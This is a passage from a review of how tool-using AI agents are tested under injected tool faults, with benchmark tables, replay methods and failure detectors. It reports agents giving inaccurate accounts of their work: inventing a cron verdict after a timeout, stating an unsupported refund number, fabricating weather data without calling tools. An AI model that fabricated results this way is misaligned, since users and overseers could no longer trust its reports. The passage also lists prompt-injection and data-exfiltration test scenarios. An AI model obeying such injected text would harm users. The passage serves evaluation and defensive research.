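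Bench2Robust makes blind retrying less rewarding, but it doesn't test the danger of repeating an action that has already gone through. When its injector returns an explicit error, it does not carry out the call, so repeating a payment can never pay twice. The test therefore can't reproduce the lost response from the refund agent's first faulted run.

The third condition also complicates scoring. Existing benchmarks give credit only for completed tasks, so an agent fails an impossible task however well it behaves. Chen and colleagues used this condition to train agents but left it out of their evaluation. They added no reward for stopping, because it might have taught agents to give up too early. ToolMaze can score this case because its list of valid routes shows when none is left, and it counts a well-founded stop as success.

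### Which faults do more damage

ToolMaze suggests that silent faults are much worse for agents than explicit ones, but Bench2Robust suggests the opposite. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on customer-service tasks for an online shop, using six explicit errors and three silent faults. They also tested a version of the prompt with recovery advice, which listed substitute tools, gave rules for retrying and stopping, and included estimates of how often earlier runs had recovered from each error.

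| Fault | Tasks completed | With recovery advice |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | 6.2% | 31.2% |
| Malformed response | 11.5% | 36.8% |
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% |
| Denied permission | 13.5% | 25.9% |
| Changed schema | 14.9% | 27.5% |
| Rate limit | 15.2% | 33.1% |
| Partial data | 20.6% | 29.1% |
| Stale data | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Wrong value | 33.8% | 29.2% |

Without advice, the model completed more tasks with silent faults than with explicit ones. This is plausible because a call with a silent fault still takes effect in this test and the agent may not need the altered detail, while an explicit error always leaves a step undone. ToolMaze, by contrast, puts its corrupted response at a step that the task depends on. The damage therefore depends on where a wrong value occurs, and a tester who alters fields at random may miss the ones that matter. For the refund agent, a delivery date of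 4 March instead of 3 March is harmless, but a missing refund costs the shop €40.

The recovery advice helped most with errors that the agent could see. It added 18 to 25 points for timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed responses, but only 3 points for stale data, and the result for wrong values got worse. Advice on how to recover from a fault is of little use to an agent that hasn't noticed the fault. The differences between individual faults are less reliable because a run can contain up to five random faults and so may count under more than one.

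These tests are deliberately harsh. Chen and colleagues normally let 40% of calls fail, and in one series of runs the unaided model completed 21.6% of the tasks at that rate. It completed 53.2% when only 5% of calls failed and about 64% when all tools worked. The failure rate may also help explain why most models scored near the maximum in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, who injected faults at half the 40% rate, although those tests also used only explicit errors and much stronger models.

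### Whether larger models tolerate faults better

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* claims in its subtitle that making a model larger does not make it more tolerant of faults. The researchers built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP tools and injects faults in the proportions found on GitHub. They tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each model ran 25 tasks three times in three agent frameworks, with and without faults.

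Faults sharply lowered the average task-completion score, which a language model awarded on a scale from 0 to 10, from 8.08 to 3.23. The larger model finished 91.1% of its runs under faults and the smaller one 95.6%. The estimated share of its normal score that each model kept was nearly the same, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −39 to +37 percentage points. The data are therefore consistent with the larger model keeping over a third more of its normal score than the smaller one, or over a third less.

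Other features of the experiment also limit what it can show about size:

- **Equal ability:** without faults, the two models scored about the same (8.37 for the larger and 8.13 for the smaller), so the tasks did not bring out any advantage of the larger model.
- **Permanent faults:** only 9 of 1,905 injected faults were temporary or intermittent. When a tool is permanently broken and has no substitute, even an excellent model can do little more than report it.
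- **Speed:** nearly all the unfinished runs hit a time limit, and the models ran on consumer computers, where the larger one may simply have been slower.

When the larger model did finish under faults, its answers scored slightly higher, 3.68 compared with 3.26. The experiment therefore found no benefit from size, but was too imprecise to rule one out.

Bench2Robust offers a broader comparison. The next table shows the share of tasks completed with working tools and with faults. The ratio is R_fault, the success rate under faults divided by the normal rate. The shop tasks are 473 customer-service requests, and the function-calling tasks are 200 tasks from BFCL.

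| Model | Shop tasks | Ratio | Function-calling tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.9% → 25.2% | 0.35 | 31.5% → 13.5% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% → 41.9% | 0.63 | 26.0% → 14.5% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2% → 49.1% | 0.70 | 39.5% → 19.0% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7% → 58.8% | 0.81 | 59.5% → 26.0% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.0% → 54.1% | 0.73 | 50.0% → 29.0% | 0.58 |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.7% → 43.8% | 0.60 | 77.5% → 38.5% | 0.50 |
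| MiniMax-M2.5 | 71.0% → 61.3% | 0.86 | 81.5% → 54.5% | 0.67 |

On the shop tasks, the four Qwen models do about equally well with working tools, but the larger ones keep far more of their success under faults. This contradicts the general claim that size does not help. On the function-calling tasks, the same models show no such trend, although the largest is clearly the best when the tools work. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing a general rule about size from the table, because the models also differ in other ways. For example, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5 have nearly the same normal success rate on the shop tasks, but their ratios are 0.60 and 0.86.

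ToolMaze's figures on model size are also hard to interpret because the models come from several developers. Zhu and colleagues fitted trend lines to six open models and found that a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 17.9-point rise in success with working tools, but only a 4.9-point rise in recovery from faults. They conclude that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary ability. Within the Qwen3.5 family, however, the 35-billion-parameter model completed 41.5% of tasks with working tools and the 397-billion-parameter model completed 42.0%. The trend in ordinary ability must therefore come largely from differences between model families, which may have little to do with size.

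In AgentRobustBench, accuracy after injected errors fell by 29 points for Qwen3-8B, 25 for Qwen3-14B and 38 for Qwen3-32B. The larger models were not consistently more robust, but the benchmark counts every decision not to retry as a failure, so part of the drop may come from models stopping more readily.

A larger model therefore won't necessarily tolerate faults better, but the evidence doesn't rule out an effect of size. All the models compared here are older than the current frontier, so testers need to measure the model they plan to use.

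They should also test it in the harness they plan to use. In the MCP-Injector experiment, one framework replanned after every round and usually switched to a different tool after a failure. Agents built with LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK more often stopped calling tools and wrote an answer. LangChain agents kept the largest share of their normal score, but they encountered an average of only 2.3 faults per run, compared with 8.6 for the framework that replanned. An agent that makes fewer calls has fewer chances to encounter a fault, so a comparison of harnesses should report both the number of faults each agent encountered and its final score.

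## How AgentCheck changes one response in a recorded run

The effect of a fault on an agent is hard to isolate because two runs can end differently even when no tool fails. AgentCheck, an open-source program from 2026, removes part of this variation by reusing tool responses from an earlier run. A developer connects it to an MCP server, the program that provides an agent's tools. AgentCheck can then repeat a recorded run with one response changed, so the developer can see how the agent reacts, add a fix and test it against the same fault.

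### One timeout in three runs

One example published with AgentCheck uses a tool called validate_cron, which checks whether a cron schedule is valid. Cron is a program that starts jobs on a schedule, such as a nightly backup. The agent runs on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

1. **Clean run:** The agent works with the real tools, and AgentCheck records every response. validate_cron returns its verdict, and the agent reports it correctly.
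2. **Faulted run:** The agent gets the same task again. When it repeats a recorded call, AgentCheck returns the recorded response without calling the tool. For validate_cron, however, it returns a timeout. The agent has no verdict, but it claims that the schedule is valid and that it has created the job. A fixed rule detects the fabrication, and the run fails.
3. **Mitigated run:** The developer wraps the tools in code that repeats a call after a timeout, and AgentCheck injects the same timeout. The new code intercepts it and calls validate_cron again. This time the real verdict comes back, the agent reports it, and the run passes.

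If the agent departs from the recorded run after the fault, the recorded responses no longer apply, so AgentCheck sends the agent's later calls to the live tools.

The fix in this example keeps the timeout from reaching the model, but it does not make the model more honest. If the repeated call also timed out, the model might well invent a result again. AgentCheck labels such a fix as confirmed, but its developers caution that this only means one fault in one scenario no longer triggers the checks.

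Some agents handle simulated failures without a fix. In another example, an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro has to create a file. AgentCheck replaces the response to its write_file call with error 403, which means the server has refused permission. The agent looks at the directory again, reads a few files for context and reports that it lacks permission.

### Twelve faults and five agents

AgentCheck's developers wrote or adapted ten scenarios for each of its 12 kinds of fault, 120 in total. They tested five agents, all at temperature zero with a limit of ten steps. Two use Gemini 2.5 Flash, one with a simple harness that only offers the model its tools and the other with ReAct, a common design in which the model writes down its reasoning between tool calls. Comparing these two helps separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. The other three use ReAct with DeepSeek-V4-Pro,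 Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini, respectively.

The best agent passed 105 scenarios (88%) and the weakest, based on Llama, passed 77 (64%). Agents rarely crashed. In most failures, they confidently used a wrong tool response.

Fixed rules determine whether a run passes. A language model also labels whether the agent noticed the problem, whether it told the user it was uncertain, and whether it recovered, stopped safely or passed on the faulty data. The rules and the labels disagree on some runs, and either can be wrong. The rules match set patterns, so they may misjudge an answer with unexpected wording.

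The developers then tried three fixes on the Llama agent: the retry, a check against the tool's schema, and a scan of tool output. For each fault, the next table shows how many of the ten scenarios the agent passed with no fix, with only the retry, and with all three fixes.

| Fault | No fix | Retry | All fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response arrives too late (timeout) | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 | 9 |
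| Denied permission | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Renamed or missing field | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Outdated value | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Two tools contradict each other | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Response answers a different question | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Empty result without an error | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Hidden instructions in the response | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden instructions in the tool's description | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Invented fact in the response | 10 | 10 | 10 |
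| Instruction to send the user's data to an attacker | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A single score for all 120 scenarios does not show the large differences between types of scenario. Without a fix, the agent passed 37 of the 40 security scenarios in the last four rows, but only 14 of the 40 with silent data faults.

The column without a fix adds up to 72 passes, compared with 77 for the same agent in the main comparison. The developers presumably ran the scenarios again for this experiment. If so, the same agent's total can vary by five passes between rounds even at temperature zero, so small differences in the table mean little.

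### Why the retry does not help with stale data

The retry raised the agent's success after timeouts from 30% to 100%. With outdated values, the agent passed three or four scenarios out of ten, whatever the developers tried. The retry code only reacts to an error, and an outdated value doesn't produce one. The developers suggest checking timestamps or setting a limit on how old a source can be. For the refund agent, the harness could block a refund if the order record is more than an hour old. This would catch the record from 13 March if it still includes its date.

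Some silent faults are easier to fix than others. At first, the agent passed only one of the scenarios in which a tool returned an empty result, but it passed seven with all three fixes. Code can recognise an empty response without knowing anything about the task, but to recognise an outdated one, it needs today's date and a rule for how old the data can be.

The 100% also depends on how long the injected fault lasts. In the validate_cron example, only one attempt fails, so a single retry always gets the real response. This probably also explains why retrying solved all ten permission-denied scenarios, although a real server would normally refuse the repeated call too.

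The same retry code could pay a customer twice if issue_refund timed out after the payment went through, and the agent would receive only the second confirmation. A developer who confirmed the fix on a read-only tool would not discover this.

It is unclear why all three fixes together did worse on timeouts than the retry alone. The contrast between timeouts and stale data is more reliable because it is large and the result for stale data hardly changed across the three fixes. But AgentCheck's developers wrote the data-fault scenarios themselves and advise treating the findings as a hypothesis. They also tested only one fault at a time, and most of the models they used are much weaker than the best current ones.

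### Where each response comes from

AgentCheck creates a hybrid setting by mixing recorded, altered and live responses in one run. It chooses between them based on how far the run has progressed. Testers can also choose by tool, for example using real tools to read data and simulated ones to change it, or by availability, simulating a response only when they have no real one.

The choice matters when one tool's response should reflect what another tool has done. Suppose the payment in the refund agent's first faulted run went through despite the timeout, and the agent looks up the order again. The next table shows where the agent would get each response. For choosing by availability, it assumes that the tester has a recorded response for look_up_order but not for the other tools.

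| Call | By point in the run | By tool | By availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| look_up_order | recorded | real | recorded |
| check_policy | recorded | real | simulated |
| issue_refund, which times out | altered | simulated | simulated |
| look_up_order again | live | real | recorded |
| Refunds shown by the second lookup | €40, from the clean run | none | none |

The second lookup should show a refund of €40. In the last two columns it shows none, so the agent may refund the customer again, as it might with a fixed mock. The first column happens to be correct only because the refund really went through during the clean run.

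### Recorded responses up to the fault

A tester can replay the recorded responses up to the fault and change the response there. Until then, the agent gets the same task and, as long as it makes the same calls, the same responses as in the recorded run. The model may still make different choices.

Recorded responses may stop being useful soon after the fault. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that navigate websites. The researchers removed the action that an agent had chosen at its first step and let it continue. In each of the next three steps, the new run chose the same action as the original in only 22% to 28% of cases. Removing an action is more drastic than altering a response, because the agent cannot repeat its original choice, but the result suggests that a tester should expect many live calls after a fault.

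Live tools return the current state, which may not match the recorded part of the run. In the write_file example, the agent created the file during the clean run. Unless the tester deletes it before the faulted run, a live directory listing will show a file that the agent was supposedly denied permission to create. A full reset isn't always enough. For the refund agent's lost response, the tester has to restore the order record to its state before the run and then add the refund that the timeout hides.

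A clean run with real tools has real effects, so the AgentCheck developers intend it for servers that only read data or run in a sandbox, an isolated copy where changes do no harm.

The second lookup is also hard to replay because it has the same arguments as the first. A replay program that matches calls only by tool and arguments may return the old record, which doesn't show the refund. To return the right one, the program also has to track how many times the agent has made the call, or what happened between the two lookups.

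### How faithful a replay is

A copy of the state that looks complete can still produce a different run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Salesforce researchers Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this using a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They saved the environment at 24 points and restored each copy five times. They replaced the model with a fixed series of actions, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment.

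The five restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copy did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decides which calls fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved this position too, all 24 cases matched the original run.

Comparing replays only with each other would have missed this error. Comparing final results would have missed it too, because the final grade was the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing a restored run with an uninterrupted one and reporting how often the two agree. They did not measure whether such differences would change a model's behaviour.

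*ReplayRCA* (2026), which looks for the step that caused an agent to fail, describes a stricter procedure for environments without randomness. It repeats every recorded action from the start and checks that each response matches the recording byte for byte before it changes anything. It then replaces one of the agent's actions and lets the agent continue. As a control, it also repeats the original action at the same point and lets the agent continue. If the agent sometimes succeeds in the control too, its successes after the replacement can't all be attributed to the replacement.

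The same control would work for a test that alters responses. The tester could replay the refund agent's run up to issue_refund several times, return the normal confirmation in half of the replays and a timeout in the other half, and let the agent continue freely each time. Comparing the two halves would then show the effect of the timeout.

### New code in an old run

AgentCheck changes a tool response and observes the agent. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a program developed at Microsoft that keeps the recorded responses and changes the code instead. The program turns a past failure into a test that developers can repeat whenever they edit their agent.

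The developer marks every point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Chronicle stores the input and output each time the run reaches one of these points. In a replay, the developer chooses which steps run live with the new code, and the others return their recorded outputs. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay.

One of their six recorded failures is a refund agent that used the order number to set the amount. For order 1042, it would have paid €1,042 instead of €40. The test works as follows:

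1. Chronicle returns the model's recorded output, which asks for the excessive refund.
2. The refund tool runs live, with or without a new limit on the amount.
3. The agent's last model step also runs live, and the test checks whether the limit blocked the refund.

The old code fails this test and the corrected code passes it. A test that replays every step, including the tool call, would return the old refund whether or not the new limit exists, so it couldn't show whether the fix works.

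Chawla and Koul also planted 192 small faults in the corrected tools for the six failures, and the tests caught 51. Of the 141 they missed, 110 could not affect the recorded case. For example, a faulty limit may still block €1,042 even if it lets €500 through. The other 31 changed only details that the tests are designed not to check, such as a status label. None of the missed faults would have allowed the recorded unsafe action again. Such a test therefore protects well against a repeat of one failure but covers little beyond it.

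The steps that return recorded outputs are easy to reproduce. Chronicle replayed the six failures in full 20 times without any difference. But a fixed program replaced the language model in all six agents, so the result doesn't show whether live steps that use a real model can be reproduced.

Chronicle has a partial safeguard against recordings that no longer match the code. It returns each tool's recorded responses in order, and it stops with an error if the new code makes more or fewer calls to a tool than the recording contains. If the recorded refund run has one lookup and the new code adds another after the payment, Chronicle would stop instead of returning the old record. It would not detect that calls to two different tools had swapped order, because the number of calls to each would stay the same.

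The safeguard also cannot detect a recorded response that a live step has made false. If the recording contains a lookup after the payment that shows a refund of €1,042, the number of calls is right. But the tool has blocked the refund under the new limit, so the recorded lookup shows a refund that was never made. Chawla and Koul note that a recorded output is reliable only if it depends on the recorded input alone, and the output of a database query does not.

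Chronicle also can't yet raise a recorded exception again during replay, so it can't fully reproduce a tool failure that began with one. This affects tests of timeouts, which programs often signal by raising an exception.

### Real reads and simulated writes

Choosing which tools to simulate lets the agent see real orders and policies without moving any money. When Zhang and colleagues divided the tools this way for rehearsals in Gecko, GPT-5-mini reached a success rate of 71.8%, compared with 67.4% when they simulated every tool.

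Much of the starting state in the experiment was easy to reproduce because each attempt began with the same simulated state and no simulated change reached the benchmark's database. A real shop's database keeps changing as customers place orders and staff issue refunds, so two runs on different days may read different records. To repeat a test exactly, the tester needs a fixed copy of the database.

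The contradiction arises when the agent reads something it has just changed, because the real order record lacks the simulated refund. Adding the refund to the record by hand works for one prepared test, but not for an agent that may change anything.

*Copy-on-Write Scoring* (2026) describes a general solution for data in a database. The agent's changes go into separate tables, and the original tables stay as they are. When the agent reads a record, the database combines the two and returns the agent's version of any row the agent has changed. After the refund agent records its €40, a second lookup would show the refund, while the shop's order record would still show none. The separate tables also record which session and operation made each change, so a tester can see what the agent did.

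This method can still produce stale data if the original tables are live. For example, if the agent adds a note to order 1042 and a staff member then refunds the kettle by phone, the agent keeps reading its own version of the row, which lacks the refund. The method also covers only what is in the database. If issue_refund calls an outside payment company, the tester still has to simulate that call and make sure its result reaches the order record.

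### Recorded responses where they exist

Choosing the source of a response by availability suits tests with thousands of public tools, many of which may be offline or have changed. *StableToolBench* (2024), a benchmark for tool use, first looks for a saved response to the agent's call. If there is none, it tries the real tool, and if the tool is unavailable, it uses a simulator. It saves the new response for reuse.

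*ToolOmni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement for a small model trained to choose among more than 16,000 tool functions. Its environment searches recorded real responses and uses a simulator if it finds no match. The simulator, MirrorAPI, is a language model that *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) presents as a mirror of more than 7,000 real services. MirrorAPI's developers also trained a version on about 110,000 saved calls from StableToolBench.

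In an example run from Huang and colleagues, the agent asks a service for a list of users without passing any arguments, and the simulator returns an error saying that input parameters are missing. The agent then switches to a function that looks up one user by number, guesses the number 1 and receives a record for "John Doe". Huang and colleagues present this as a successful recovery, but the agent retrieved only one user instead of the list. The simulator may also have produced an error that the real service would not return.

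StableToolBench looks up saved responses by the tool's category and name, the function and the arguments, so the same call always gets the same response once it is saved. This works well for converting units or looking up a film's cast. It fails for look_up_order because the arguments are the same before and after a refund, so the agent could still read "refunds: none" after refunding the customer.

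The time when a response entered the collection can also matter. If a service is offline during the first test, StableToolBench saves the simulator's response and will use it even after the service is back online. Two testers who start with the same collection but run their first tests on different days may therefore get different environments.

*ParaAgent* (2026), another project that trains agents, also adds simulated responses to a collection that began with real ones. Unless each entry is labeled with its origin, a tester can't tell which responses came from a real service. A simulator's error can then be mistaken for real data, and a later simulator trained on the collection may learn it.

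Comparisons between agents are not entirely fair even when the labels are correct. An agent that makes common calls will mostly receive recorded responses, while one that makes unusual calls will more often receive simulated ones. A fault may require unusual calls, for example when the agent has to replace a broken tool. Testers should therefore report how many simulated responses each agent received and check whether its failures occurred mainly after those responses.

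## How failures are detected from traces

After injecting a fault and recording the run, a tester still has to decide whether the agent failed. Reading traces by hand is slow. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal et al., 2026), a study of failed runs, annotators spent an average of 22 minutes on each of 170 traces. Testers therefore automate the decision by applying fixed rules, using a language model as a judge, or comparing the result with a known correct one.

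### One trace and three detectors

Suppose the refund agent handles the timeout badly in its first faulted run. The payment service completes both payments below, but neither response reaches the agent.

| Step | Agent's action | Tool response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | look_up_order: order 1042 | kettle, €40, delivered 3 March, refunds: none |
| 2 | check_policy: damaged goods, 12 days after delivery | full refund allowed within 30 days |
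| 3 | issue_refund: order 1042, €40 | request timed out |
| 4 | issue_refund: order 1042, €40 | request timed out |
| 5 | Final answer: "Your refund of €40 is on its way. The refund number is 90." | none |

A rule is a fixed condition that ordinary code checks. One useful rule flags identical calls in a row, such as steps 3 and 4. Another checks whether each value in the final answer appears in a tool response. It finds €40 in the order record, but no response contains a refund number. Rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but somebody has to think of each one in advance.

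A judge, such as FLARE's Failure Agent, reads the trace along with a description of the task. Here, a judge should notice that the agent risked a double payment and claimed a confirmation it never received. It could also object if the agent had just written "you'll see the money soon", which contains no value for a rule to check. But the judge can't tell from the trace that €80 has left the shop's account.

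A comparison with ground truth checks the outcome against something the tester knows independently of the agent. Here the payment ledger should contain one refund of €40, but it contains two. This establishes that the run failed but doesn't explain why.

The detectors can disagree when the details change:

| Run | Rules | Judge | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both payments go through | Flag the repeated call and the number 90 | Probably flags the run | Wrong: €80 |
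| Only one payment goes through | Flag the repeated call and the number 90 | Probably flags the run | Correct: €40 |
| The order record is stale, as in the second faulted run | Find nothing | Flags the run only if it notices the old date | Wrong: €80 |

In the middle row, the ledger is correct even though the agent invented a refund number. Catching both double payments and fabrications therefore requires more than one detector.

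### Known answers in RetryRealistic

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* describes RetryRealistic, a test environment in which every task has a known answer. Its eight tools read and write files, list folders, check whether a file exists, run shell commands, query databases, send web requests and do arithmetic. The files and databases are real, and the operating system enforces the file permissions. The web server runs locally and returns prepared data.

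Each of the 30 tasks specifies which call will fail and offers another way to get the answer. There are nine faults. A retry works half the time after a timeout, a network error or a locked database. The other six faults persist: denied permission, missing authentication, a missing file, malformed output, partial data and a script that exits with an error.

The researchers ran each of four agents 525 times with faults. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known answer and classified it as one of three outcomes. An answer is correct if it gives the right result, fabricated if it asserts a wrong or unsupported value, and an honest failure if it reports that the data is unavailable or gives no result.

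| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Claude Haiku and DeepSeek gave a similar share of correct answers, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. None of the four is a current frontier model.

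The labels "fabricated" and "honest failure" cover more than their names suggest. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The run counts as fabricated, although the agent invented nothing and correctly added the rows it received. The refund agent does much the same when it trusts a stale record. "Honest failure" also includes runs in which the agent never produced an answer.

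Partial data led to the most fabrication (38.3% of runs), while denied permission led to honest failure in 78.1%. The researchers then kept the point of failure the same and changed only the tool's response. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when given partial data and in 16.0% when told the data was unavailable, which is good evidence that the content of the response matters. The researchers also claim that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the choice of model does, but the fault accounts for only 6.1% of the variation and the model for 3.8%.

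The true effect of partial data may be larger than 38.3%. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, it changed nothing, for example because the tool had only one row to return. However, the paper reports no results for runs without faults, so it is unclear how often these agents would have given wrong answers anyway.

Kraishan found that reasoning variants recovered no better than ordinary models, but written reasoning helped in RetryRealistic. When the agents had to act without first writing down their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. An instruction never to state a value that no tool had returned reduced fabrication to 13.7%. It did not help with partial data, presumably because the agents did not realise that anything was missing.

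### Repeated calls and unsupported values

RetryRealistic also shows that the refund example's rule against repeated calls is a poor detector of fabrication. Among runs with persistent faults, agents that retried the same failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of cases and failed honestly in 82.2%. Agents that retried it at most once fabricated in 20.7%. Based on the number of runs in each group, flagging three or more retries would have caught about 9 of roughly 293 fabrications. The rule is still useful for finding agents that waste calls or repeat an action like issue_refund.

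Checking the answer's values works better. The researchers added a monitor, which uses a stronger model to advise the agent once an error has occurred. It also puts the final answer through four checks:

1. If the answer contains no value that code can check, ask the agent to state its result again.
2. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, recompute it from the rows that the tools returned.
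3. Otherwise, reject the answer if none of its main values appears in a tool response.
4. Ask a language model whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

An agent whose answer fails a check can revise it once. With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Some of this improvement probably comes from the advice rather than the checks.

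The third check would accept the refund agent's answer, because €40 appears in the order record and one supported value is enough. A stricter rule that required support for every number would catch the invented refund number. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tried such a rule on GPT-4o mini. It stopped 62 answers, but only 24% of them were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers, so stopping answers at random would have worked better. These percentages depend on a crude scoring method that Gurram criticises in the same paper. The rule often mistook list numbering and parts of dates for unsupported values, and it would also flag the "five" if the refund agent told a customer to allow five working days.

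Neither version helps much with partial data. The monitor only reduced fabrication in those runs from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs, because it acts only after an error and partial data doesn't produce one. Recomputing the answer doesn't help either, since $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

An early version of the monitor used a language model to judge directly whether an answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The model had no access to the right answers, so its judgments were not much better than chance.

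### Cohen's kappa and two ways of judging

The researchers also tried using a language model as a judge to classify the agents' behaviour, with labels such as retry loop, drift from the goal and fabrication. Two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified 216 runs and chose the same label for only 67%. When they compared answers with the known results instead, they agreed with each other on 94%.

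These percentages include agreement by chance. If two judges each flagged a random 10% of runs, they would agree on 82% of them, because both would leave 81% unflagged and both would flag 1%. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. To calculate p_e, one multiplies the rates at which the two judges use each label, then adds the products. Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance. The two random judges would score about 0.

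The paper gives kappas of 0.58 for behaviour and 0.91 for answers. It doesn't state the chance agreement, but the formula implies values of about 0.21 and 0.33:

Behaviour: κ = (0.67 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.58

Answers: κ = (0.94 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.91

Chance agreement is higher for answers because there are only three possible outcomes. The judges still do much better on answers after the correction.

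The researchers sensibly conclude that testers should prefer comparison with ground truth, but their experiment changed two things at once. It gave judges both the correct answer and a simpler set of labels. The labels matter because an agent can go into a retry loop and then fabricate a result, so two careful judges might describe the same run differently. A more informative test would have judges choose among the three outcomes without seeing the correct answer.

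Kappa also measures agreement, not accuracy. Both judges are Anthropic models, so they may make the same mistakes, and the paper doesn't compare either with people.

### A validator that checks calls and results

Gurram had three people label 100 traces as correct or incorrect, and all three agreed on 91. They could still have been wrong on those, because the reference texts they used only described the task, for example "Event deleted", so they could not check whether an agent's claims were true.

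Gurram therefore wrote a structured validator, a program that uses no language model and checks the trace against the calls and results the task requires. The tools are simulated, and most of them always give the same response to the same arguments, so the program can work out what a correct call would have returned. It makes four checks, shown here with the refund trace.

| Check | What must be true | Refund trace |
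|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent executed every required call, in a valid order | Passes |
| Parameters | The arguments match the customer's request | Passes |
| State | The changes made are exactly those required | Fails: two refunds instead of one |
| Answer | The answer contains every required value, and correct tool responses support its values | Fails: no response contains refund number 90 |

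A run is correct only if it passes every applicable check. For the state check, the tester would have to look at the ledger, because neither timeout shows whether the payment went through.

The validator's verdict differed from the annotators' majority verdict on 18 of the 85 traces it could check. Gurram compared these 18 traces with recomputed tool responses, which supported the validator's verdict in 16 cases and were ambiguous in the other two. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without using any tool. The comparison strongly supports the validator's verdicts, although Gurram made it alone and had developed the validator while looking at some of the same data.

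It also helped explain a strange result from Gurram's earlier analysis. In that experiment, an injector changed one argument of the agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester, just before the tool ran. Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to reject 95% of these errors, but it had no opportunity to do so because the injector changed the call after the model had written it.

The harness executed no tool calls from Gemini in 190 of the 200 runs. Gemini usually wrote a call and a final answer in one output, and the harness accepted the answer without executing the call, so the injector had nothing to change. The earlier analysis counted these missing errors as rejected ones, which gave the same 95%.

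The validator could check 175 of these runs. In 165 of them Gemini had not executed a tool, and in 89 it had fabricated a result. Gemini's error rate was about 95% both with and without the injected error, so a fault test that measures only the difference between the two conditions would make it seem perfectly robust. The harness is partly responsible, because a harness that executed the call before accepting an answer would have prevented much of the problem.

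The old scoring method missed these failures because it accepted an answer that contained certain words from the reference text. An answer with an invented temperature for Mumbai could therefore match "Weather analysis for Mumbai". In 306 runs without injected errors, Gemini scored 63.4% with this method and 5.6% with the validator.

A poor detector can also hide the effect of a fault on agents that do use their tools. Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, each pair with one run that had the changed argument and one that didn't. According to the validator, the changed argument raised the share of failed runs from 52.4% to 74.5%. When three language-model judges graded the runs using the reference texts, the share rose only from 67.2% to 69.7%, mainly because the judges rejected so many answers in both conditions.

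Ground truth can also be wrong. In 360 of the 945 tasks that the validator could check, the benchmark's stored solution contradicted the request given to the agent, for example by using a different product number. Gurram had the validator derive the solution from the request instead. A tester who changes the order number in a customer's message to the refund agent must also change it in the expected result.

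### Finding the step that caused the failure

Knowing that a run failed doesn't tell developers what to fix. AgentRx looks for the critical step, which Barke and colleagues define as the first failure from which the agent does not recover. It works as follows:

1. Convert the trace to a standard format.
2. Have a language model write constraints from the tool descriptions and the written policy, if there is one.
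3. At each step, have the model write further constraints based on the task and the run so far.
4. Check each constraint at the steps where it applies, using code for exact comparisons and a language model for the rest.
5. Record every violation along with the evidence.
6. Give a judge the trace, these violations and a checklist of nine types of failure, and have it choose the critical step and the type.

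In one example, an agent in an online shop reports that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx writes a constraint that counts the options in the tool response. The count is not 11, so AgentRx records the contradiction.

In the refund trace, a constraint might require the agent to look up the order before repeating a refund. Step 4 violates this constraint, and step 5 violates another, which requires any refund number to come from a tool response. The judge should choose step 4 as the critical step, because the agent has no tool for recovering the second €40. If the first refund had failed, however, step 4 would have done no harm and step 5 would be the critical step. The trace would be the same in both cases, so the judge also needs the ledger to tell them apart.

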